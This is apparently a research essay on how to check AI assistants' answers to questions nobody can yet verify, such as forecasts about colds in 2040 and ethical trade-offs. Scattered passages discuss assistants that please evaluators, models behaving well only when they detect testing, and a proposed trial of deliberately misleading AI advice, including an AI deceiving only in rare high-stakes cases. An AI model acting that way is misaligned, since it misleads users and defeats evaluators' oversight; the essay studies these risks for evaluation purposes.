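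*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and supports it with experiments on language models. The stronger model can do well only if its supervisor is reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and too much training makes it fit the supervisor's errors. For a question about 2040, nobody knows how accurate or well calibrated the human supervisors are.

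Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. A large model may have trouble predicting a small model's mistakes. Imitating a human evaluator could be much easier, because the large model learned from human writing and so was trained on many more examples of human mistakes.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Another way to imitate questions nobody can check is to give the model correct answers only to easy questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using school and university science, general knowledge and arithmetic problems. They sorted the questions in seven ways, including by school grade, experts' difficulty ratings and number of reasoning steps. In one comparison, they gave a model high-school questions with answers, then tested it on university questions.

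Researchers compared a model's scores on hard questions after giving it easy questions with answers, hard questions with answers, or no examples. Easy examples usually produced 70 to 100% of the improvement that hard examples did. That share can be high even when accuracy is low. If a model got 50% of the hard questions right without examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples would have produced 80% of the improvement, but the model would still be wrong 42% of the time.

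Hase and colleagues suspect that the easy examples drew out knowledge the models already had. If so, the method should work for a hard question whose answer the model has already learned. But the model may have no such knowledge of how people will feel about nasal sprays in 2040. The researchers also saw signs that performance may fall when the gap in difficulty is large enough. That gap is hard to measure for questions nobody has answered.

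Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained models to produce answers and another model, the evaluator, to judge them. They used competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5, with human guidance only on levels 1 to 3. The evaluator learned to judge whether each step of a solution was correct, and they then used it to choose among other models' solutions to problems at all five levels.

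A model with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) solved 52.5% of the test problems when the evaluator helped choose from 1,024 attempts. Without an evaluator, the best result for a model of that size trained on the easy levels was 46.0%, achieved by taking the most common answer among 256 attempts. Some of the difference may come from the larger number of attempts. Neither figure is a score on hard problems alone, because the test also included problems from the easy levels, which make up roughly 45% of the full collection.

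Mathematics is a favourable case for this method because the rules for a valid step are the same in a level-5 solution as in a level-2 one, even though the level-5 solution may have more steps. An evaluator that has learned those rules can keep using them. A fourteen-year forecast has more steps than a one-year forecast, and some of them depend on conditions that may change during that time.

### Whether training on graded tasks improves ungraded ones

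Developers now do much of their training on tasks that a computer can grade, especially mathematics and programming. A program runs a test or checks a proof, and rewards the model if the answer passes. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asks how much such training improves performance on other tasks. She distinguishes whether a task has a definite answer from whether anyone can check it easily. A proposed way of making a chemical either works or doesn't, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem has no single right answer, yet a computer can easily check whether it has the required number of lines.

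Toner sees clear signs that training in one subject helps somewhat with others. Models trained on more computer code did better on reasoning problems unrelated to code. Models trained on mathematics and programming have also learned to notice errors, go back and try again, and split problems into parts, which should help with many subjects.

Other cases are harder to interpret. OpenAI's Deep Research got strong reviews for searching the web and writing up its findings, but OpenAI had also trained it directly on browsing tasks. Toner can't tell how much of its skill came from training on mathematics and code. She notes that researchers have no principled way to predict how well skill on one task will carry over to another.

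The successes since then don't settle whether the results carry over to questions nobody can check yet. According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in geometry in May 2026. This is impressive evidence that the model can solve a new problem, but the problem was in mathematics, where models' answers are graded during training. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted in the article, suspects that models imitate the steps in their many training examples and don't reliably learn a general method. If he is right, their ability should carry over less to subjects without such examples.

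The evaluator-pleaser problem also makes the spillover hard to measure. Somebody has to judge whether an assistant has improved at ungraded work, usually a person or another AI, and Toner warns that an AI judge's marks may not track what people care about. Higher marks could mean that the assistant has become better at the work or better at pleasing its judges.

A fairer test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the graded mathematics and code and one without, and compare their live forecasts about politics or health. If the first copy scored better, that would be good evidence that its ability had carried over to forecasting. It would not be evidence of how that copy uses the ability on a question no outcome will settle.

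### The researchers could check all along

The researchers in these experiments had the correct answers and used them to decide which methods worked. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against those answers many times during development, though they left their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of these checks.

On the language tasks, the researchers recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap when they stopped training at the best moment, which they could find only by looking at the correct answers. They called this "cheating" and didn't count it as a valid method.

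The choice of method is a less obvious problem. Training a series of steadily larger models helped with chess, made little difference to the language tasks in early experiments and did not help with human preferences. Rewarding confidence improved results on most of the language tasks but worsened them on a few. The researchers learned this by scoring every method on every task. A developer who wanted the most truthful answer about colds in 2040 would have to pick a method without knowing which of these tasks the question most resembles.

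The models had probably also seen material like the test questions while learning from human writing. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this in an experiment with images, where the stronger model had learned from pictures without labels. It still became considerably more accurate than the weaker model that supervised it. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen people's answers, but people can easily check whether a model has recognised an object in a picture.

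A model may still treat a question as checkable when the answer is hidden. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in an experiment may not continue outside it.

Researchers could come closer to the real situation by having someone else keep the correct answers to the hard questions. Without seeing any of those answers, the researchers would choose a training method, decide when to stop training, and write down how accurate they expect the model to be. The other person would then score the model once. If the researchers' predictions were usually close across many subjects, a user would have some reason to trust their prediction for a subject with no answers, although every subject tested would still be one that people can check.

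### Advice meant to mislead

A tester can also assume that the assistant is misleading people and measure how well they cope. Finnveden proposed for Forethought a "lab" of 1-to-12-month forecasts that would include such a test. One team would make an AI's advice as misleading as possible without making the deception obvious, and the researchers would see whether the people using the AI noticed or ended up with terrible forecasts.

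The trial by Schoenegger and colleagues didn't test this, because they instructed their biased assistant to reason badly rather than to lead people to a wrong answer. Finnveden also cites an evaluation in which models were much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. But that was in 2024, and an AI that is worse at persuading people of falsehoods may still succeed often enough to matter.

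If people made terrible forecasts, Finnveden would conclude that an AI with its own reasons to deceive could mislead them about events months or years away. He thinks it could probably mislead them even about next week, if the situation was recognisably rare and the stakes were high. An AI that misled people only in such situations could keep an excellent record on everyday questions. Terrible forecasts would show that people can't count on noticing this kind of deception and need some other reason to believe that an assistant is honest, but they wouldn't show that any existing assistant is deceptive in this way.

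A good result would be less conclusive, because a more capable AI might find tactics that the team had missed. People who know they are in such a trial may also be more suspicious than they would be at work. In a fair comparison, some participants would have an honest assistant, and none would be told which kind they had. Otherwise, participants could do well against the misleading AI by ignoring all advice, which would also deprive them of a good assistant's help.

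For assistants already in use, Finnveden suggests having people talk to the AI about one topic and then answer questions on related topics. If they systematically do worse than before, the AI may be misleading them, whether or not anyone intended it.

The misleading-advice trial would also give a donor a way to weigh the risk. Suppose, with invented Brier scores, that people score 0.20 alone, 0.15 with an honest assistant and 0.35 with a misleading one. If the same scores applied to the donor's question, and the donor thought there was a 25% chance that the assistant was misleading, the expected score with it would be

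0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.20

That is no better than working alone, so if the chance is any higher, the donor should ignore the assistant. An ordinary evaluator-pleaser would probably do less damage, because it tells people what they would find plausible anyway and doesn't steer them towards a particular mistake. If it worsened their score only to 0.22, the assistant would be worth using unless the chance that it was an evaluator-pleaser was above about 71%.

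## Indirect checks before the answer is known

Nobody can score a forecast about colds in 2040 yet, but a tester can still look for signs that it is wrong. The assistant's probabilities may contradict each other, skilled forecasters may disagree with it, or a second AI may find a mistake in its answer.

### A bet that can't lose

The simplest rule that probabilities have to obey is that the chance of an event and the chance of its opposite add up to 100%:

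P(A) + P(not A) = 1

An assistant might give a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040 and, when asked separately, an 85% chance that they won't. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if its event happens, a bettor can buy both tickets for 92 cents. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so the bettor makes 8 cents whatever happens to colds. If the prices had added up to more than $1, the bettor could have profited by selling both tickets. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

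Some contradictions are harder to spot. Suppose the assistant gives a 40% chance that regulators will approve a new nasal spray by 2035, a 20% chance that colds will halve if they do, and a 4% chance that both will happen. The last figure should be 8% (0.4 × 0.2). A bettor can exploit the mistake with three bets:

- Buy a ticket on both events for 4 cents.
- Sell a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if regulators approve the spray and colds halve, with a refund if they don't approve it.
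- Sell a fifth of a ticket on approval for 8 cents, which costs the bettor 20 cents if regulators approve the spray.

| Result | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, and colds halve | +96¢ | −80¢ | −12¢ | 4¢ |
| Approval, but colds don't halve | −4¢ | +20¢ | −12¢ | 4¢ |
| No approval | −4¢ | 0 | +8¢ | 4¢ |

### Consistency and later accuracy

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI forecasters that break fewer of these rules are also more accurate. The researchers took questions from Metaculus, Manifold and news articles, and had a language model write logically related ones. Each forecaster answered every question separately. The original questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also calculate Brier scores.

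They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in an imaginary market that opens at the forecaster's probabilities. If the forecaster gives an event probability *a* and its opposite probability *b*, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

−2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)]

The measure is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. The researchers counted 0.01 or more as a violation, which is about what forecasts of 50% and 60% give. The two forecasts for colds, 7% and 85%, give 0.017. The measure is stricter about probabilities near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 89% and 1% miss 100% by ten points, just as 50% and 60% do, but they give 0.057 because 1% is only one-eleventh of the 11% that would match 89%.

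The table shows how strongly inconsistency on each rule correlated with the Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Correlation, forecasting-site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question in other words gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
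| If A guarantees B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
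| P(A) equals the average of its values with and without B, weighted by the chance of B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| **All ten together** | **0.62** | **0.49** |

The two rules that multiply probabilities had the strongest correlations on both sets of questions. This may be because they are harder to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, but fails these two, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

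The overall correlations are less impressive when compared with a simpler predictor, the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Those error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with Brier scores on the same two sets. Better models tend to be better at everything, including consistency. A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random variation in the answers, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. But Paleka and colleagues built their forecasters from only eight language models and warn that the pattern may not hold for later ones. With so few forecasters and ten rules to pick from, the highest correlation, 0.92, is also probably inflated by luck.

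OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, violated the first rule on more than half of the questions. Researchers disagree about how much this has improved. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that most models reliably handle events that exclude or contain each other, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) finds that forecasting systems still commonly break even simple rules, such as that a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%.

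The remaining contradictions may be small. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), a model answered 14 related questions about a share price on each of 100 occasions. By exploiting contradictions in its answers, a bettor could have guaranteed an average profit of about 0.2% of the money staked. The guaranteed profit reached 1% on only six occasions. As contradictions become rarer, consistency will also become less useful for telling good forecasters from bad ones.

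### Consistent and wrong throughout

An assistant can pass every check with forecasts that are consistent but wrong. Suppose it assigns a 100% probability to each of three events, which are that regulators will approve the spray by 2035, that most Americans will use it, and that colds will halve by 2040. It also calculates the probability of every combination correctly. No bettor can guarantee a profit against these forecasts, because all three events could happen. If none of them does, the assistant's Brier score on the three questions is 1, the worst possible.

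Making inconsistent forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily help either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaces its answers with the nearest consistent ones, as their imaginary trader would. It would change the 7% and 85% for colds to about 10% and 90%, which is worse if 7% was right. The forecaster broke fewer of the rules the researchers had corrected for, but it was not reliably more consistent on other rules, nor was it reliably more accurate.

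*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes a more successful correction. When forecasts conflict, its method revisits the model's reasoning on the related questions instead of only adjusting the numbers. This significantly improved consistency and accuracy, perhaps because a contradiction can reveal a fact that the model's reasoning included on one question but omitted on another.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

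Agreement between forecasters is another signal available before the outcome is known. Reciprocal scoring encourages it by rewarding forecasters for correctly predicting what another skilled group will answer. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can agree without doing careful research. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize if their answers match. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, all do a quick search and answer 100 million, or all do nothing and answer zero. If the other two answer zero, the third gains nothing by doing research.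 The paper proposes including at least one person whom everyone knows to be conscientious, so that the others have to work out what careful research would show.

Shared bias is a harder problem. In the researchers' model, a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the others, with weight π, which depends on the prize. The forecaster does best to report

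(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

The model assumes that nobody's information is biased, so a forecaster's own estimate is also the best guess at what the others will say. But suppose someone thinks there is a 15% chance that colds will halve and expects everyone else to say 7%. If the prize matters three times as much to them as the truth, they do best by reporting 9%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to be biased. That may be true for questions like those in their records, but a donor needs it to be true for questions about 2040.

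In their first study, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities in early June 2021, including what oil prices, Covid-19 cases and the temperature in New York would be on 30 June. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One could win prizes for accuracy, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. Median scores on the main measure of error, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group.

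Rewarding people for predicting the panel's estimates worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered people's whole range of estimates, it produced only about two thirds as much improvement. The study is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people when a well-informed panel exists. But the questions resolved within four weeks, and the superforecasters were more accurate than the participants on the main measure. If the panel were badly wrong on a question, this incentive would reward people for copying its mistake.

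The second study used questions closer to the donor's. In summer 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 and how that number would change under various policies. They assumed each policy took effect immediately, so they didn't have to consider what would lead a government to adopt it. The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

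Nobody can score the ranking, but the forecasts without a policy change can be compared with actual deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. People can underestimate a pandemic and still know which measures work best, so these errors don't show that the ranking was wrong. Later research supported some of the ranking, including the low rankings of contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, though the studies defined them differently.

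Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring for long-range questions too. AI researchers describe a related method in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). It scores a model by how much its answer helps another model predict a third model's answer. The researchers present the method as resistant to deception, but if all the models share a mistake, an answer containing that mistake may also help with the prediction.

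### When AI models make the same mistakes

AI models may make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. At 0.77, averaging three equally good models reduces random error only as much as averaging

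3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast miss in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters would have identical errors. So 0.77 exaggerates how much the models share mistakes that a better forecaster would avoid.

On multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models are more likely to share their errors, so agreement may become less informative as models improve. Douven (2026) explains in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*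 that averaging helps when errors are weakly correlated, which a wide spread of estimates doesn't guarantee.

Disagreement between models can be more useful. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (March 2026) had a second model read the first model's answer, then measured how improbable the answer's words were according to the second model. In their example, the first model confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, but the second assigns "1942" a low probability, which suggests a mistake.

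One measure of how well this works is how often a wrong answer surprised the second model more than a right one did. Guessing would give 50%. On MMLU, the second model's surprise scored 73%, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. Models of similar size from different developers checked each other effectively on these questions, so the checker didn't have to be much more capable than the model it checked.

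The signal fails when both models make the same mistake. On one set of trivia questions, judging Mistral's answers by how improbable they were according to Qwen scored only 42%, worse than guessing, although Mistral's own uncertainty scored about 85%. Gorbett and Jana tested only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, on questions with known answers, and never used a checker less accurate than the model it checked. The method also doesn't carry over easily to forecasts, because a second model might give "7%" a low probability just because it would have written "8%".

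If one assistant estimates a 7% chance that colds will halve and another estimates 40% from the same evidence, the donor knows that at least one estimate is wrong. If both estimate 7%, the donor learns less, because both assistants could have made the same mistake.

### Checking answers to unsolved questions

Some questions have no known answer, but an expert could recognise a correct one. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 such questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started with about three million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old, had enough readers and votes, and seemed to have an objective answer. Most are about mathematics and science, but some ask for things like the title of a half-remembered novel.

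The project relies on the idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. The researchers tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult exam with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly, but was right 65% of the time when judging other models' answers.

Their validator checks an answer in three stages. A model first guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each stage three times, and the answer has to pass every time.

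The best version of the validator, which used two models, correctly judged 85.4% of 500 answers to exam questions. Rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time, because the published figures imply that only 65 of the answers were correct. The validator was still useful because 40% of the answers it accepted were correct (16 of 40), compared with 13% of all 500. However, it also rejected 49 correct answers.

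Models produced answers that passed validation for 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. People managed to check 91 of these and confirmed an answer to 10, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers cited publications that don't exist, which the validator missed because it couldn't look them up.

The fall from 40% to 11% doesn't prove that the validator works less well on unsolved questions. On the exam, it accepted about 25% of correct answers and 5.5% of wrong ones. If it did the same on questions where only 3% of the answers are correct, the chance that an accepted answer is correct would be

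(0.03 × 0.25) / (0.03 × 0.25 + 0.97 × 0.055) ≈ 12%

People also find it easier to show that an answer is wrong than to show that it is right, so wrong answers are probably overrepresented among the 91 they finished checking. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart without knowing how many of the rejected answers were correct.

Simple validators also overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same developer, a bias that would matter to anyone choosing an assistant. The three-stage version largely removed it. When Nie and colleagues ranked the answering models using six validators, the order changed unpredictably from one validator to the next. They therefore don't rank models by validation alone, and leave the final decision to people. The models in the project date from 2025, and newer ones can probably solve and check more of the questions.

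The project's approach suits mathematics better than forecasting. An expert may be able to follow a proof line by line even if they could never have found it, but deciding whether 7% is the right forecast for 2040 is about as hard as making the forecast.

### Trusting the signal on a new kind of question

Researchers compared these signals with known answers, which gives reason to trust them. Consistency correlated with accuracy on questions from 2024, reciprocal scoring worked on forecasts for the same month, and the validators picked out better answers on an exam. Using these signals for questions about 2040 assumes that the relationships still hold, which is the third premise applied to the check.

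A contradiction is a mistake no matter how far off the answer is, so it doesn't depend on that assumption. But the donor still can't tell which figure is wrong.

Passing a consistency check is weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that an assistant is good at long-range questions. On resolved questions, good assistants pass the check 90% of the time and bad ones 60%. If those rates also hold for long-range questions, a pass raises the donor's estimate to 60% and a failure lowers it to 20%. If bad assistants pass just as often as good ones on long-range questions, the result should not change the estimate. The check is worth running if the donor thinks good assistants are at least somewhat likely to pass more often on long-range questions too.

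Passing several indirect checks may be little better evidence of accuracy than passing one. If a widely cited survey greatly overstates how many people would use a daily nasal spray, an assistant that relies on it can still give consistent forecasts. Other models that read the same survey will agree, and a validator will confirm that the survey exists. Additional checks provide more evidence when they could fail for different reasons, for example when one of the forecasters has run a small trial of the spray and seen how many people stop using it.

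Researchers can also test whether a signal still predicts accuracy when questions take longer to resolve. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. If testers keep early forecasts from enough different systems, they can see once the questions resolve whether the most consistent systems were also the most accurate about four years ahead. A strong correlation would be better evidence for using consistency on long-range questions than anything available now.

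## Questions with no agreed way to settle them

Waiting until 2040 won't settle whether the donor to Intercept should value preventing a great many colds over preventing a few deaths, because people who disagree about this may expect exactly the same outcomes. Many philosophical, ethical and conceptual questions are like this. To answer them, the donor can rely only on ways of reasoning that have worked on other kinds of question.

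### Dai's objection and Finnveden's reply

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and philosophy, raised the problem in May 2023 when commenting on Davidson's proposal to find out which types of argument work better for true claims than for false ones. Dai pointed out that in philosophy, people have neither a list of claims known to be true or false nor a clear understanding of which arguments are good and which are manipulation. Some misleading tactics may also be specific to philosophy. For instance, an argument about free will might persuade people by switching between two meanings of "could have done otherwise". Researchers might never see that trick in the subjects where they can train an AI to detect misleading tactics.

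Lukas Finnveden shared the concern but thought it was a reason to like such proposals. He expected that developers would, by default, teach AIs to imitate human reasoning, either by writing what people would write or by producing arguments that people would find convincing. An AI could also predict what people would think after more reflection, but at best these approaches only speed up human reasoning. Finnveden saw few plausible ways to do better. One was to find practices that work where people get feedback and use them where they don't.

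He also argued that all human ability in philosophy may come from this kind of transfer. Evolution selected genes for practical success, yet humans became much better at philosophy than their chimp ancestors. Cultural evolution seems to have favoured some habits that improve deliberation. People who hope that more intelligent humans would be better philosophers are also relying on transfer, because intelligence tests use tasks on which testers can recognise excellent performance.

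Dai granted that transfer could help. But he found it equally plausible that philosophy partly involves a different kind of thinking from empirical reasoning, in which case practices learned on empirical questions would miss something important.

Finnveden's argument is good evidence that some transfer happens, because humans are better philosophers than chimps even though our ancestors didn't survive by being right about questions like free will. It is weaker evidence about how far transfer goes. Humans still disagree about whether many small harms can outweigh a death, and if that question has a right answer, selection for practical success has left many intelligent people with the wrong one.

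The link between practical and philosophical ability may also be weaker in AI, according to a reader who shares Dai's view and commented on *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a 2026 Forethought article. The abilities of AI systems are already more uneven than people's. England started the Industrial Revolution and invented analytic philosophy, which suggests that the two abilities go together, but philosophy may have helped technology mainly through one-time contributions such as logic.

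### What machines might miss

Dai had set out his reasons in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). Metaphilosophy studies what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. Dai's first conjecture is that philosophy is what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. People can sometimes notice that a question is unlike anything they know, and feel confused instead of confidently applying an old habit. Dai thought machine-learning systems lacked this ability and extrapolated almost at random. Today's assistants can at least write that a question is confusing, so the contrast is less sharp than it was in 2019.

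Another conjecture is that philosophical debate may have no natural end. A proof settles a mathematical dispute, but someone can always answer a philosophical argument with a new counterargument. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may change its answer at any time. Even if it eventually settles on the right answer, nobody watching can tell whether its current answer is final.

A commenter on the essay gives the example of knowledge, which philosophers long defined as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to this definition in 1963. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't seem to know it. A tester in 1900 who graded assistants against the accepted definition would have marked down an assistant that raised the stopped clock as a counterexample.

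Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: people propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and what they learn changes how they do both. For example, a philosopher who has read Gettier may start checking whether other definitions can be met by luck. Dai thinks an AI could perhaps learn to imitate the evaluations, and developers could then search for the ideas it rates highest. But he thinks there are too few examples for an AI to learn how to propose ideas, and that training data can't capture how learning changes people's reasoning, because this happens inside their heads. Unless people understand philosophy better, he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out those two parts is safe.

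However, mathematicians' insights also happen inside their heads, and AI models have become very good at mathematics anyway. Developers could grade the models' attempts, so the models didn't need a record of how mathematicians think. This suggests that evaluation, which Dai considers the easiest part to imitate, is the main obstacle. An AI that imitates people's evaluations also learns their mistakes, and philosophy has no proof checker to correct them.

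### Bricks, dust specks and a measure of health

How much carries over depends on the task. Suppose someone tells the donor that no single cold is as bad as a death, so no number of colds is. An assistant can show that this inference is invalid by applying the same form of argument to something people can check. It would imply that if no single brick can break a shelf, no number of bricks can, and people can disprove that by piling enough bricks on the shelf.

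An assistant that learned to spot this mistake with bricks should also spot it in ethics, so Finnveden is right here. But an invalid argument can have a true conclusion, and the person could repair this one by adding a premise, such as that minor harms to different people don't add up the way weights do. The argument would then be much stronger, and we couldn't use bricks to test whether the new premise is true.

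It is harder to judge how much weight an intuition deserves. In a thought experiment that Dai mentions, people choose between one person being tortured and an enormous number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. Many feel strongly that the torture is worse, however many people get dust in their eyes. A tester can show that gut feelings about huge numbers are often unreliable. For example, most people are surprised that a million seconds is about 12 days and a billion is about 32 years. That is some reason to trust the feeling about dust specks less.

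But the results with seconds fit at least two rules. One is to distrust any gut feeling that involves a huge number. The other is to distrust gut feelings about quantities but not about right and wrong. The rules differ on whether to trust the gut feeling about the dust, but not on any question the tester can score. If Dai is right that philosophy needs its own kind of thinking, choosing between these rules may be an example of it.

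It is harder still to judge whether a new concept clarifies anything. Health economists compare illnesses using the quality-adjusted life year, in which a year of perfect health counts as 1 and a year of worse health counts as less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cold reduces a person's quality of life by 10% for a week, and an average death costs 40 years of good health. One cold then costs 0.1 × 7/365 ≈ 0.0019 of a year, and the number of colds that equals one death is

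40 / 0.0019 ≈ 21,000

The concept adds some clarity by separating how bad a cold feels, which researchers can study, from how to add up harms to different people. But the calculation assumes that the harms add up, which is what the two sides disagree about. A donor who finds the figure of 21,000 satisfying may think it has settled the question. A tester could measure whether the concept reduces arithmetic mistakes or helps people agree, but it could do both even if the assumption were false, just as philosophers could agree on a mistaken definition of knowledge.

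### Choosing a method by its results elsewhere

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes the researcher Carl Shulman's more ambitious version of Finnveden's idea. Researchers would train several superintelligent AIs to form beliefs in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, for instance, and another to simple theories. The researchers would see which AI does best on questions whose answers they can check, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then trust its answers in philosophy.

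The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, considers this arguably the most promising plan, but he thinks it could fail. Good reasoning about checkable questions might mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while being right about ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions. The contest could then favour an AI that gives intuitions little weight because it usually has data to use instead, and that AI would reason badly about ethics, where intuitions may be some of the only evidence. Adelstein hopes that superintelligent AIs would lack common human biases and so have better intuitions, but an intuition can be wrong without any bias that checkable questions would reveal.

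The choice of contest can also favor one side of a philosophical dispute. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. People who take only the closed box usually end up with much more money. Many philosophers still recommend taking both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and taking the extra $1,000 can't change them. If researchers selected AIs by their winnings, they would get AIs that take one box. Philosophers who would take both already accept that people who take one box win more money, so this result would give them no reason to change their minds.

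The philosopher Timothy Williamson, by contrast, holds that philosophy's methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from each other. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) concludes that, if he is right, AIs able to automate the other sciences could automate philosophy too, although the post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right. One respondent asks why, if Williamson is right, people have useful though imperfect formal accounts of mathematical and scientific reasoning but nothing similar for philosophy. That is evidence of a difference, but a formal account may just be harder to find for philosophy, and people reasoned well about physics long before they had a formal account of scientific reasoning.

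### Instructions that people can read

Finnveden compared his approach to imitative generalisation, a method in which an AI turns what it has learned into instructions that people can read. Paul Christiano proposed it under the name "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*.

In her example, people want an AI to identify dog breeds, but they don't know the breeds themselves. They have a set of labelled pictures in which every husky is standing on snow, and a set of unlabelled pictures in which some huskies are on grass. An AI trained in the usual way might learn that a picture with a lot of white in the lower half shows a husky. It would do perfectly on the labelled pictures and fail on the grass. Imitative generalisation tries to prevent this in three steps:

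1. The AI searches for written instructions that people find plausible and that would lead them to the right labels for the known pictures.
2. People use the best instructions to label some of the new pictures.
3. The AI learns from those labels and handles the remaining new pictures.

People can't rate millions of possible instructions, so other models learn to imitate their ratings during the search. Each set of instructions gets a score:

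score = log P(instructions) + Σ log P(correct label | picture, instructions)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions before they see the labelled pictures. The second adds up, over all the labelled pictures, how likely people following the instructions would be to choose the correct label. Suppose the instructions "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a lot of white at the bottom" fit the labelled pictures equally well, so that the second term is the same for both. If people find the first instructions 1,000 times as plausible, their total is higher by log 1,000.

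People work out how a lesson from one set of pictures applies to a different set, and the AI only imitates them on pictures of the same kind. This is meant to avoid producing an AI that aims to please its evaluators.

The main difficulty is finding a form for the instructions that can hold everything the AI has learned and that people can still understand. Teaching someone a dog breed is much easier with pictures than with words, and Barnes doubts that text could convey what a model has learned about how proteins fold. Developers could instead give people a neural network with labels on its parts, such as "detects dog ears". But people might not notice a false label. Labelling the snow detector a husky detector would work perfectly on the original pictures, and people would have to notice that the detector ignores ears, tails and fur. Barnes describes the method as more of a research proposal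 than an algorithm.

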